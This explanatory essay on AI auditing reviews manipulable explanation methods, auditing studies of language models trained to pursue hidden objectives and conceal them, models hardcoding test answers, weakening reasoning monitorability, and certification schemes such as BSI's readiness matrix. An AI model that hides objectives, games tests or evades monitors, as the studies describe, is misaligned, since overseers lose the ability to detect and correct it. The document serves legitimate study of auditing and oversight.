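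A company could also train the network to produce misleading heatmaps. Juyeon Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that developers can adjust a network's weights so that its heatmaps highlight a different region while its accuracy hardly changes. The test with random weights wouldn't reveal this, because the heatmaps still depend on the weights. Covering the highlighted region probably would reveal it, because the score wouldn't fall much.

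A third trick works against methods that test a model on many altered inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to classify real people but detected the artificial variations and applied a harmless rule to them. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, then often attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless rule. The X-ray company could do something similar by sending every image with a grey rectangle to a second network that ignores the letter. An auditor with the code would find the second network, while one without it could use natural comparisons, such as two X-rays of the same patient taken on the same day, one with the letter and one without.

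Explanations can mislead even if nobody intends them to. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict how changes to the input would affect that behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

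### Auditors searching for a planted objective

To measure whether explanations help auditors find faults, researchers need systems whose faults they already know. They can secretly train a fault into a language model, then ask auditors to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the answers. The researchers gave their language model invented documents about odd biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases even at the user's expense. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then examined the model. Three had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it queries.

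Human teams can't repeat such an experiment once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

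Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) re-examined the model that favoured chocolate, this time with automated auditors and a new tool. The tool uses one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to try to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training favours descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The auditors had no access to the data that gave the model its hidden objective.

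| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Marks, Treutlein and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks, Treutlein and colleagues | Queries only | 0 of 1 team |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, and a program that lets the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
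| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, and changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Anthropic | Descriptions of activations | 12% to 15% |
| Anthropic | Other tools, without these descriptions | Under 3% |

The percentages aren't comparable between experiments, because the models and the rules for success differ. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an audit report with one correct accusation and nine false ones would be of limited use. Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference in the 2025 result, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

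In *AuditBench*, the most successful tools worked without explaining anything, by producing many varied outputs in which the agent could spot the behaviour. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

A correct clue didn't always help the agent. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In other cases the agent hardly used a helpful tool or wasted time on false leads. The same autoencoder did help with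 a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 audits with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, though it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals.

Anthropic's natural-language descriptions of a model's activations can be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the descriptions sometimes mention things that weren't in the text the model was reading, such as a white jacket in a description of a rhyme about a rabbit. A good reconstruction of the activation doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training objective measures only the reconstruction. In principle, the copy of the model that writes the description and the copy that reconstructs the activation from it could use ordinary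 words as a private code.

The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. For the rhyme, the description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words. They then converted the original and edited versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, so the description was at least partly faithful. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

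### Faults that nobody planted

Tools that find deliberately planted faults may not find those that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had trained in, and had an AI agent predict which changes to the input would affect them. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's new method, than with the conversation alone. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop Anthropic's method, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

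Their explanation is that planted behaviours often leave obvious traces, such as a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. Natural behaviours usually depend on something in the input. The tools mostly detect both the input feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The output of Anthropic's method explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

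A complete investigation that tests 5 to 15 changes to the input costs about one or two dollars, so an auditor who can provoke a fault should start by changing the input and measuring what happens. Tools that read a model's activations are most valuable for questions that these experiments can't settle, such as whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test. However, nobody can directly check the tools' results on those questions.

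Auditors could also retrain a suspect model slightly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have yet to compare it with other ways of auditing.

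### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who finds a plan to cheat there has strong grounds to investigate. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model is not cheating, and it is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to figures from the report cited by the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models tested earlier, the figure was at most 6 minutes.

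## The Certification Readiness Matrix

An auditor can check the X-ray company's records and detection rate fairly well, but can confirm much less about its security or its coloured overlay. In 2022 Berghoff and colleagues made a table, the *Certification Readiness Matrix*, to show such differences for AI systems in general. They wanted to help decide which audit methods to develop first, because they expected the AI Act to apply within two to three years and many necessary methods didn't exist yet.

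### Rows, columns and scores

The rows of the matrix are the lifecycle phases and the ways a system is embedded in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The seven columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, explainability, traceability and risk management. Each cell has a score for how well an auditor can examine that property in that phase, from 0 (not at all, shown in red) to 10 (fully, shown in green).

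For the X-ray network, the cell for security in data collection would show how well an auditor can tell whether someone planted misleading images. The cell for security in operation would show, among other things, how well an auditor can tell whether a customer is copying the network by sending it thousands of images. These cells need separate scores because the first task involves tracing images to their source and the second, looking for unusual patterns of use.

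Some columns overlap. The whitepaper defines security partly as robustness against attacks, so a network's tendency to change its answer when a few pixels change could fall under both the security and robustness columns. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call their table one of several possible views. They mention an alternative, a tree in which broad properties branch into narrower ones.

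The matrix's name is somewhat misleading. According to a footnote, it is a "conceptual heuristic" and is not intended as a certification scheme under German or EU cybersecurity law. A product with all green cells would be easy to audit but could still fail the audit.

### Ten talks as evidence

The matrix grew out of a one-day workshop in Berlin on 26 October 2021, the second in a series that BSI, the TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI had started a year earlier. Three of the ten talks covered research, four covered experience in industry and three covered standards.

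| Subject of the talk | What it offered an auditor |
|---|---|
| Federated learning | A way to identify participants who sabotage joint training, by comparing their contributions |
| Very small neural networks | A lane-keeping controller with 19 neurons that people can study one by one |
| Attacks on self-driving cars | Attack scenarios, such as a sticker that stops a car from recognising a stop marking on the road |
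| Camera systems in cars | A method for testing a network under increasing disturbance |
| Test data for automated vehicles | Three criteria: enough data, accurate labels and relevant objects |
| AI service providers | Microsoft's scale for how well a company manages training and versions |
| An app that looks for skin cancer | TÜV Austria's catalogue, which brought up issues with privacy and biased data |
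| Risk classes | A scheme that rates AI by the damage it could do and how far people depend on its decisions |
| AI in healthcare | Standard procedures for testing models on undisclosed data |
| Biometrics | A list of AI-specific weaknesses that existing audit schemes don't fully cover |

Berghoff and colleagues designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers hadn't prepared their talks with it in mind. A chart in the whitepaper shows which cells each talk covered well, partly or not at all. No talk covered every property. The authors then estimated scores for individual applications and entered the highest score for each cell in the combined matrix.

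The authors had no written rules for these estimates and relied on experience and intuition. They also withheld the matrices for the individual talks "to avoid possible misunderstandings", so readers can't see which talk a high score came from. For some talks, it's unclear what they scored. Federated learning is a way of training models and the risk classes are a way of sorting them, so neither is an application that someone could audit. According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's work, all the speakers helped write the whitepaper. Some may therefore have scored their own methods.

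### What taking the highest score does

The highest score answers a reasonable question: has anyone shown that an auditor can examine this property in this phase? The trouble starts when people read several cells together. Suppose the authors had scored two systems like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Performance | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray network | 8 | 2 |
| Lane-keeping controller | 2 | 8 |
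| Combined matrix | 8 | 8 |

Auditors can't establish both how well either system performs and how it reaches its outputs. Someone who saw only the combined matrix might conclude that they can.

The same thing can happen within a column. If auditors could examine the security of one product's training data and of another product in operation, the combined security column would look good for both phases, even though each product would have a phase in which nobody could detect an attack.

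Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. Suppose ten cases all deserve a 4, and the estimates follow a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 5.5 on average, or about 5.9 with twenty cases. This is a serious flaw in a tool for tracking progress, because a larger workshop would seem to show progress even if audit methods hadn't improved.

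Low scores are more informative, because if the highest score in a cell is 2, none of the ten cases did better. But a low score is useful only if at least one talk covered the cell properly. Otherwise it may just reflect the choice of speakers. Publishing the individual matrices alongside the combined one would solve most of these problems.

### The pattern and what it leaves out

Traceability, risk management and, to some extent, performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt classical methods to them. Berghoff and colleagues thought security, safety, robustness and explainability needed the most work.

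Two of the talks illustrate why. According to the summary of the talk on service providers, well-managed training and version control directly help with traceability and risk management, but only indirectly with security, robustness or explainability. The talk on biometrics covered systems such as face-recognition border gates. An auditor can measure how often a gate admits the wrong person, but a low error rate among ordinary travellers doesn't rule out a pattern that causes the gate to misidentify someone.

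The authors warn that the informative value of the scores "should not be overrated". The difference between the two groups of columns is more credible than any single score, because there is a good reason for it that doesn't depend on whether someone thinks a cell deserves a 6 or a 7.

The matrix has no columns for bias, privacy or human oversight. Berghoff and colleagues limited it to properties that concern IT security and safety, are technical, and can be assessed objectively. They consider the omitted properties very important too, and say others could add columns for bias and privacy.

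Objectivity isn't a convincing reason to leave out bias. An auditor can measure whether the X-ray network misses more pneumonia cases in women than in men with the same kind of test used for the overall detection rate. The acceptable difference depends on people's values, but so does the acceptable number of missed cases overall. Human oversight is also hard to separate from safety. The X-ray product is safe only if a radiologist reads every image, so an auditor who scored its safety within the hospital would have to consider oversight anyway.

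### Scoring rules for two cells

Berghoff and colleagues intended to write scoring requirements for all cells within a year. With a row for each of the six phases and three kinds of embedding, the matrix would have 63 cells, and defining all eleven possible scores for each cell would take 693 descriptions.

*Scoring rules* for two cells in the X-ray network's matrix might look like the ones below, each of which starts from a specific claim. The first claim is that the company can name the hospital and scanner behind every image it used to train the April version. The second is that changing each pixel by at most one shade of grey cannot make the network miss a pneumonia case it would otherwise flag.

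| Score | Traceability in data collection | Security in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor has no way to investigate where the images came from | The auditor has no way to test the claim |
| 3 | The auditor can read the company's description of its sources but can't check it | The auditor can try standard attacks |
| 5 | The auditor can trace a random sample of images through the company's records | The auditor can also use the weights to design attacks for this network |
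| 8 | The auditor can also compare the sample with the hospitals' own archives | The auditor can prove the claim for each image in a random sample |
| 10 | The auditor can trace every image and rule out that the company used any others | The auditor can prove the claim for every image within the intended use |

The X-ray network would get 8 for traceability. An auditor could repeat the training to check for unlisted images, but rounding differences between runs might prevent an exact match, so the check wouldn't quite rule out unlisted images.

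It would get 5 for security. An auditor with the weights can search for a successful attack, but current verifiers usually can't prove the claim for a network this large. Randomised smoothing doesn't help either, because its guarantee covers only alterations far smaller than changing every pixel by one shade.

A different security claim, such as one about who can open the weights file, could score much higher. The 2022 matrix defines each cell only by its row and column, so two people could justifiably give the same cell very different scores if one assessed a claim about access rights and the other a claim about attacks.

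*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) shows that written definitions are feasible, at least with fewer levels. Its *maturity matrix* divides each lifecycle stage into subcategories and defines three levels for them. "Basic" is the minimum experts expect, while "Intermediate" and "Industry-Leading" describe the state of the art and best practice. A second table lists who has enough responsibility at each stage to be worth questioning.

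Assessors use this maturity matrix, by contrast, to judge how well an organisation builds and runs an AI system and how good the results are. The X-ray company could be "Industry-Leading" in testing its network against attacks, but an auditor still could not confirm that no attack will succeed.

### What became of the matrix

The scoring rules were due around May 2023. On 7 June 2023 von Twickel, who co-wrote the whitepaper, presented the matrix in Brussels at a conference of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The slides contain no scoring rules, but they add two dimensions, the conditions of a particular use and the progress of research. Users could capture these by comparing several matrices, for example one for chest X-rays and another for border gates, or a new one every year.

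A separate matrix for language models would be especially useful. These models may recognise a test, so they would probably score lower than the X-ray network in the performance column.

According to the slides, BSI still needed a modular catalogue of requirements, with instructions for adapting it to any use, and shared data and simulations to make audits comparable. It planned to develop general guidelines from experience gathered in separate fields, including healthcare, finance, mobility and language models. Another workshop, on generative AI, was to follow in Berlin on 10 November 2023.

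BSI still describes the workshops as yearly, but the only workshop whitepapers in its overview are from 2021 and 2022, although the overview includes other publications from as late as 2025. The promised rules and the updated matrix have apparently never appeared.

BSI's work on cars took a different approach, rating individual requirements. Alagarswamy and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the matrix with von Twickel, assessed how easily an auditor can test each requirement and how much effort it takes to adapt it to a particular use. They give three examples:

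| Requirement | Testability | Effort to make it specific |
|---|---|---|
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | High | Minor |
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | High | Major |
| Explanations help to compare the trained model with its intended design | Medium | Minor |

The "high" in the second row is consistent with the matrix's low scores for security, even though the worst case can include an attack. The requirement is only that the system stay accurate enough under a specified attack. A full security audit would also have to deal with attacks that nobody has thought of.

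For the requirement on explanations, the team specified that the traffic sign network's decisions should depend on a sign's figure, colour or shape. They generated heatmaps for 60 images of each class of sign. The heatmaps highlighted the centre of the images, so the network passed. This is weak evidence because the images were close-ups with the sign in the middle, so even a poor explanation method could have highlighted the centre.

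In a 2025 whitepaper, BSI itself questioned whether explanation methods are secure and reliable enough for assessments.

The agency's more recent work, including its 2025 guideline for cars and the draft framework described in the security firm usd's *A5*, focuses on audit criteria and procedures. These may be more useful to manufacturers than a matrix. The X-ray company can work towards a requirement to detect 90% of pneumonia cases, but it can't do much about a score of 4 that reflects the state of research.

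### Whether other audits show the same pattern

The pattern comes from the matrix team's own workshop, so it needs checking against other evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews which qualities AI audits assess. It covers 58 documents selected from 4,259, most of which came from database searches in November 2024. The 58 are about audits that go beyond the model to examine how a system's parts work together, or how the system interacts with people, its surroundings or other AI systems.

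| Column in the matrix | Auditability according to the whitepaper | Share of the 58 documents that assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Partly high | 69.0% |
| Traceability | High | 56.9%, counted under transparency |
| Risk management | High | No separate figure |
| Robustness | Low | 48.3% |
| Safety | Low | 22.4% |
| Security | Low | 20.7% |
| Explainability | Low | 19.0% |

On the whole, audits more often assess the properties that the whitepaper considers easier to audit. The last three properties differ by only one document each (13, 12 and 11), so their order is not meaningful.

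Robustness doesn't fit the pattern, probably because a simple test, such as blurring a few hundred X-rays, is easy to run even though it gives little evidence of whether a system is robust. Davis and colleagues counted this kind of assessment without judging whether the audits achieved their aims, so the 48.3% doesn't contradict the low scores for robustness.

For the same reason, the review can't confirm the other scores. Auditors may rarely assess security because it is difficult, because clients don't ask for it, or because auditors leave it to IT security specialists. Nearly two-thirds of the documents also propose an auditing approach instead of applying an existing one, so the figures partly reflect what researchers would like to audit. The evidence isn't completely independent either, since one of the 58 documents is the paper by Alagarswamy and colleagues, though leaving it out would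 hardly change the percentages.

The matrix has no columns for lack of bias, fairness, or privacy, so it can't give a full picture of what people want from audits. In the review, lack of bias appears in 44.8% of the documents, more than twice the share for security. Fairness appears in 31.0% and privacy in 19.0%.

It also supports including rows for a system's surroundings. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots hadn't been trained to counter its errors. An audit of the software alone could have missed the lack of training.

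Few methods exist for auditing a system as a whole. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which over 57% of the measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. They also found audits that conflated the two. One, described as an audit of AI systems for detecting melanoma, measured only the models' performance, such as the share of melanomas they detected. Such a result wouldn't show whether doctors in a hospital notice the model's warnings or act on them.

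In a 2025 study, Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined 435 tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but saw gaps in areas such as discovering harms and holding companies to account. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping of the AI Act contains far more controls than tests, which fits the whitepaper's view that auditing is easier where the evidence consists of documents. The practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues rated what a robustness audit should include, so their answers don't show how well such audits work.

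None of these studies measured how often auditors reach the right verdict. Researchers could measure this by removing records from some copies of the X-ray product, planting backdoors in others, and asking independent teams to audit them. If the teams found nine out of ten missing records but only two out of ten backdoors, that would be much better evidence for the pattern than the authors' intuition.

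## Catalogues, assurance levels and indices

The Certification Readiness Matrix rates the state of audit methods, so it can't help a hospital choose between two neural networks that read X-rays. Other schemes produce a result for a particular product, audit or company. Some are catalogues of requirements that an assessor works through, some grade how thorough an audit was, and others assign points or letter grades based on documents.

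### Fraunhofer's catalogue, step by step

The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues is essentially a long questionnaire, and auditability is only one of its topics. The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each dimension consists of *risk areas*. Reliability has five, including robustness and uncertainty estimation.

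For the X-ray network, an assessment might go like this (the entries are invented):

1. The company writes a profile of the product. It states what the network does, who uses it, and where the network ends and the queue software begins.
2. The assessor rates the *protection needs* in each dimension, meaning how much harm a failure could do. Reliability gets "high", because a missed pneumonia can injure a patient. If the need is low, the assessor can skip the detailed questions for that dimension.
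3. For each risk area, the company analyses the risks and sets objectives. Under robustness, it writes that the network may miss cases on images from unfamiliar scanners, and that it should do nearly as well on those as on familiar ones.
4. The company turns the objective into a criterion: the network must flag at least 88% of confirmed pneumonia cases on each of five scanner types that supplied no training images.
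5. It lists its measures under four headings. For the data, it has collected images from more scanners. For the AI component, it has trained the network on images with altered contrast. For the embedding, the software sends images from unknown scanners to the ordinary queue. For operation, staff check the detection rate every month.
6. The assessor decides whether the evidence meets the criterion and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the verdict on one risk area.
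7. The assessor combines the five risk areas into a verdict on reliability, and does the same for the other dimensions.
8. Finally, the assessor looks for conflicts between dimensions. If the company deleted all patients' ages to protect their privacy, that helps with data protection, but nobody can check any more whether the network misses more cases in children, which is a matter of fairness.

The company chose the 88% itself. Fraunhofer IAIS's summary of the catalogue, *AI Assessment Catalog*, explains that it lists established metrics where they exist and helps users formulate criteria for their own application. The catalogue can't supply a pass mark for chest X-rays, because the same questions also have to work for software that reads job applications. A positive overall verdict therefore means that the company convinced an assessor that it has dealt with the risks it identified, to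 a standard that suits the product. Two X-ray networks could both get this verdict even if one detects 92% of cases and the other 85%.

Fraunhofer IAIS presented a new edition of the catalogue in Bonn on 7 December 2026. According to the press release *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (idw, 2026), it draws on trials with companies and refers extensively to the AI Act. People have downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times since 2021. The new edition marks the end of a project in which Fraunhofer IAIS worked with three universities, the standards body DIN and BSI. The partners also built a test platform and prototype tools for examining models and data, which should make the catalogue less dependent on paperwork. Fabian Malms, who led the project, says it has shown on companies' real systems that trustworthiness can be demonstrated. Poretschkin adds that systems that plan and act by themselves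 pose new problems for assessors.

### BSI's catalogues

AIC4, BSI's catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning, is narrower. It would apply to the X-ray company if hospitals sent their images to the company's servers over the internet. AIC4 builds on C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires a cloud provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that these risks must include attacks specific to AI. A customer who wants to assess a service's information security fully needs both audit reports.

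An AIC4 audit produces a report, not a certificate. BSI neither chooses the auditors nor receives their reports, so a hospital must judge the auditor's quality itself. BSI also says that how far robustness and explainability can be audited is still an open question. AIC4 handles explainability by requiring the provider to analyse whether its service needs explanations, take suitable measures if it does, and document the limits of those measures. The X-ray company could conclude that radiologists don't need the coloured overlay, remove it, and meet the criterion by giving its reasons.

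A clean AIC4 report means the provider has suitable procedures for the information security of its AI. It doesn't cover whether the company may legally process patients' data, and it covers bias only where bias affects information security. A network that misses more pneumonia cases in women than in men could therefore get a clean report. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues.

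For the financial sector, BSI has published a separate catalogue of almost 100 criteria in ten areas. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* lists fairness, security, robustness, transparency and traceability among the catalogue's subjects. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes a companion catalogue for generative AI in public administration. A catalogue for one sector can be more specific than a general one. For example, a criterion for a credit-scoring model could use defaults on past loans as the benchmark, which would not apply to a model that reads X-rays.

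In a catalogue of almost 100 criteria, a high count of criteria met shows that a system has few gaps, but not how serious they are. For example, two banks could each meet 97 of 100 criteria, where one fails the three that protect customers from wrongful rejection and the other fails three on the format of its documents.

In July 2026 BSI published a draft of a more general framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and invited comments until 31 August. According to usd, the first criteria form a basic module for any technology and any use. The audit method follows C5 and builds on ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. Under this standard, an auditor can give *reasonable assurance*, stating that the company meets the criteria, or do less work and give *limited assurance*, stating only that they saw nothing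 to suggest the company doesn't meet them.

C5 audits also come in two types. Type 1 examines whether a company's controls are suitable on a given date, and type 2 also examines whether they worked over several months. If A5 keeps this distinction, the X-ray company's customers might learn from a type 1 audit on 1 March that the company has a rule requiring a second radiologist to reread new diagnoses. They would probably learn from a type 2 audit covering March to August that the head of development waived the rule in April. A favourable opinion from either audit would not establish how many pneumonia cases the network finds.

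### A catalogue tried on an art installation

Few reports describe what happens when someone works through one of these catalogues. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* describes how three Austrian researchers tried to certify part of RIOT, an art installation, with Fraunhofer's catalogue. In RIOT, a visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face. A small neural network from EmoPy, a public software package, classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues. The researchers chose this system because its code was public and manageable, and because emotion recognition can be a high-risk use under the AI Act.

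They rated protection needs as medium in four dimensions and low in two, "transparency" and "safety and security". To limit the work, they then examined only reliability and fairness.

The main obstacle was that the developers had left the project years before. The lead developer answered questions, but had forgotten some details and could no longer change anything. Nobody had published the trained network that the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was EmoPy's standard one. For documentation, they had only code repositories, articles, a video and a TED talk.

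The system failed the assessment, which could only pass or fail it as it stood. In an ordinary certification, the assessor would report the gaps and the developers would fix them. The researchers thought reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation. Fairness was much further from being certifiable, because the developers had not defined which groups to compare or a metric for comparing them, and had hardly analysed possible bias.

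The researchers found the catalogue thorough but slow to work through. It gave little guidance on how to answer its questions, some of which were almost duplicates. The catalogue also concentrates on documents and never deals with code directly. That suits a company that wants to keep its code secret, but a project with excellent code and no documents can hardly use it.

In their second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt the network to test and improve it. The rebuilt version classified 53.9% of the images correctly. Guessing among four emotions would give about 25%, so this looked mediocre but usable.

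Then they looked at the network's *confidence*, the percentage it assigns to the answer it chooses. This was only about 27%. They also calculated the *entropy* of its outputs, which measures how evenly the network spreads its percentages over the possible answers. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub> are the shares for the four emotions, the entropy is

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> ln p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> ln p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>4</sub> ln p<sub>4</sub>).

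The highest possible value is ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four emotions get 25%. The network's value was 1.38, which fits outputs such as 27%, 25%, 25% and 23%, so its top emotion scored barely higher than the others. The original documentation contained accuracy figures and tables of which emotions the network confused, so readers could not have noticed this.

The researchers then gave the network more layers, added a third collection of images and labelled the faces by gender, race and age.

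| | Rebuilt original | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

They concluded that the improved network met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Their own figures make this less convincing, because a network's average confidence should roughly match its accuracy. The rebuilt original's confidence was about 27 percentage points below its accuracy, but the improved network's seems to be about 10 points above, assuming that both figures come from the same images. A developer can also raise a network's confidence by stretching the differences between its outputs, without changing any of its answers. Higher confidence is therefore not in itself a sign of reliability, and in a hospital a wrong answer can do more harm if the software presents it as almost certain.

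The required accuracy was 60%. The improved network reached 54.9% on blurred images, which the researchers accepted because the installation can avoid blur. It reached 45.6% for people over 70, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers left this as a known limitation because they found no further training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience. These decisions are reasonable for an art installation, but the X-ray company could argue in the same way that children are not its main market. The catalogue relies on an assessor to object, and in this study the assessors had built the network themselves.

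It is also unclear how much the study shows about RIOT. The original network had 15,640 adjustable parameters according to the first study, while the rebuilt one had about 1,700 according to the second, so the two may behave differently. The labels for gender, race and age came from another AI program, which also makes mistakes.

Running the network exposed a weakness that was not apparent from the documents. Autischer and colleagues recommend the catalogue mainly as a guide during development. They note that passing it gives no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard.

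### One audit too late and one too early

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) reports a trial of a lighter procedure on two systems. The auditors first map a system's lifecycle with its developers and select the steps worth auditing. For each step, they take the relevant questions from an EU self-assessment list and then examine documents, roles and responsibilities. The researchers chose this list because a database of known risks, the usual starting point for an audit, is hard to obtain for machine learning. The questions also help the auditors decide which remedies to recommend.

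One system recommends settings for a safety-related motor that moves a heavy object, taking into account conditions such as temperature and slope. An engineer picks a setting from a ranked list and enters it by hand. The system was almost ready for market, and the auditors could no longer get some of the data and models from its development. They left data management out of the audit, partly because the data came from an older system that others had already examined.

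The auditors still found a gap, because nobody logged which recommendation the engineers chose. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the engineers thought about the list or simply took the top entry. The auditors suggested shuffling the list in a trial run. If engineers kept choosing the top entry when a better one was further down, they would be relying on the system too much.

The other system was part of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, its cameras monitor the patient's face, and the robot stops if the software detects pain. Ethicists had already studied the project in depth, but it was still early research, and work on the data and models had produced too few records to audit. The auditors could examine the plans and say which records the developers should start keeping, but they couldn't check whether the software recognises pain.

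Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors need a set of auditability criteria to check before they plan an audit. They also suggest reporting the share of lifecycle steps that an audit covered, as programmers report the share of code that their tests run. This share would not reflect what the auditors found. Their evidence is limited to two systems from members of their own consortium, and they don't propose any specific criteria.

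### Levels that grade the audit

Suppose one auditor sends queries to the X-ray network for three weeks and finds nothing wrong. Another has full access for a year and reports that the network misses a third of severe cases. The year-long audit has the worse result but is much more reliable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this kind of reliability. They extend the distinction accountants make between limited and reasonable assurance. The levels are meant for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

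| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can use | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal values; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
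| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Manipulated monitoring systems or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks of the hardware and inspections at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but their work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can reveal that a company published only its best results.

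The higher levels are meant to uncover deception. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company pays the auditors, who track how much computing power the company uses because a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and is trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This approach is modelled on the verification of arms control treaties, and one suggested use is for an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

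Higher levels also widen the audit from a single system to the whole company. This guards against what the paper calls *abstraction errors*, which means drawing conclusions about the whole from a part. If auditors find that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, they don't know whether the company's staff use an internal version without that restriction. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot would not find this out, whereas an AAL-3 audit covers every internal system.

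*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for developers of frontier models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 the authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Some well-known outside tests would not even reach AAL-1. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

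Other audits could be hard to classify because each level combines duration, access, methods and the auditor's independence. If a company paid auditors and gave them a model's weights for three weeks, the audit would exceed AAL-1 in access but fall short of AAL-3 in almost everything else. The auditors could avoid confusion by naming the highest level whose conditions they fully met and listing what went beyond it.

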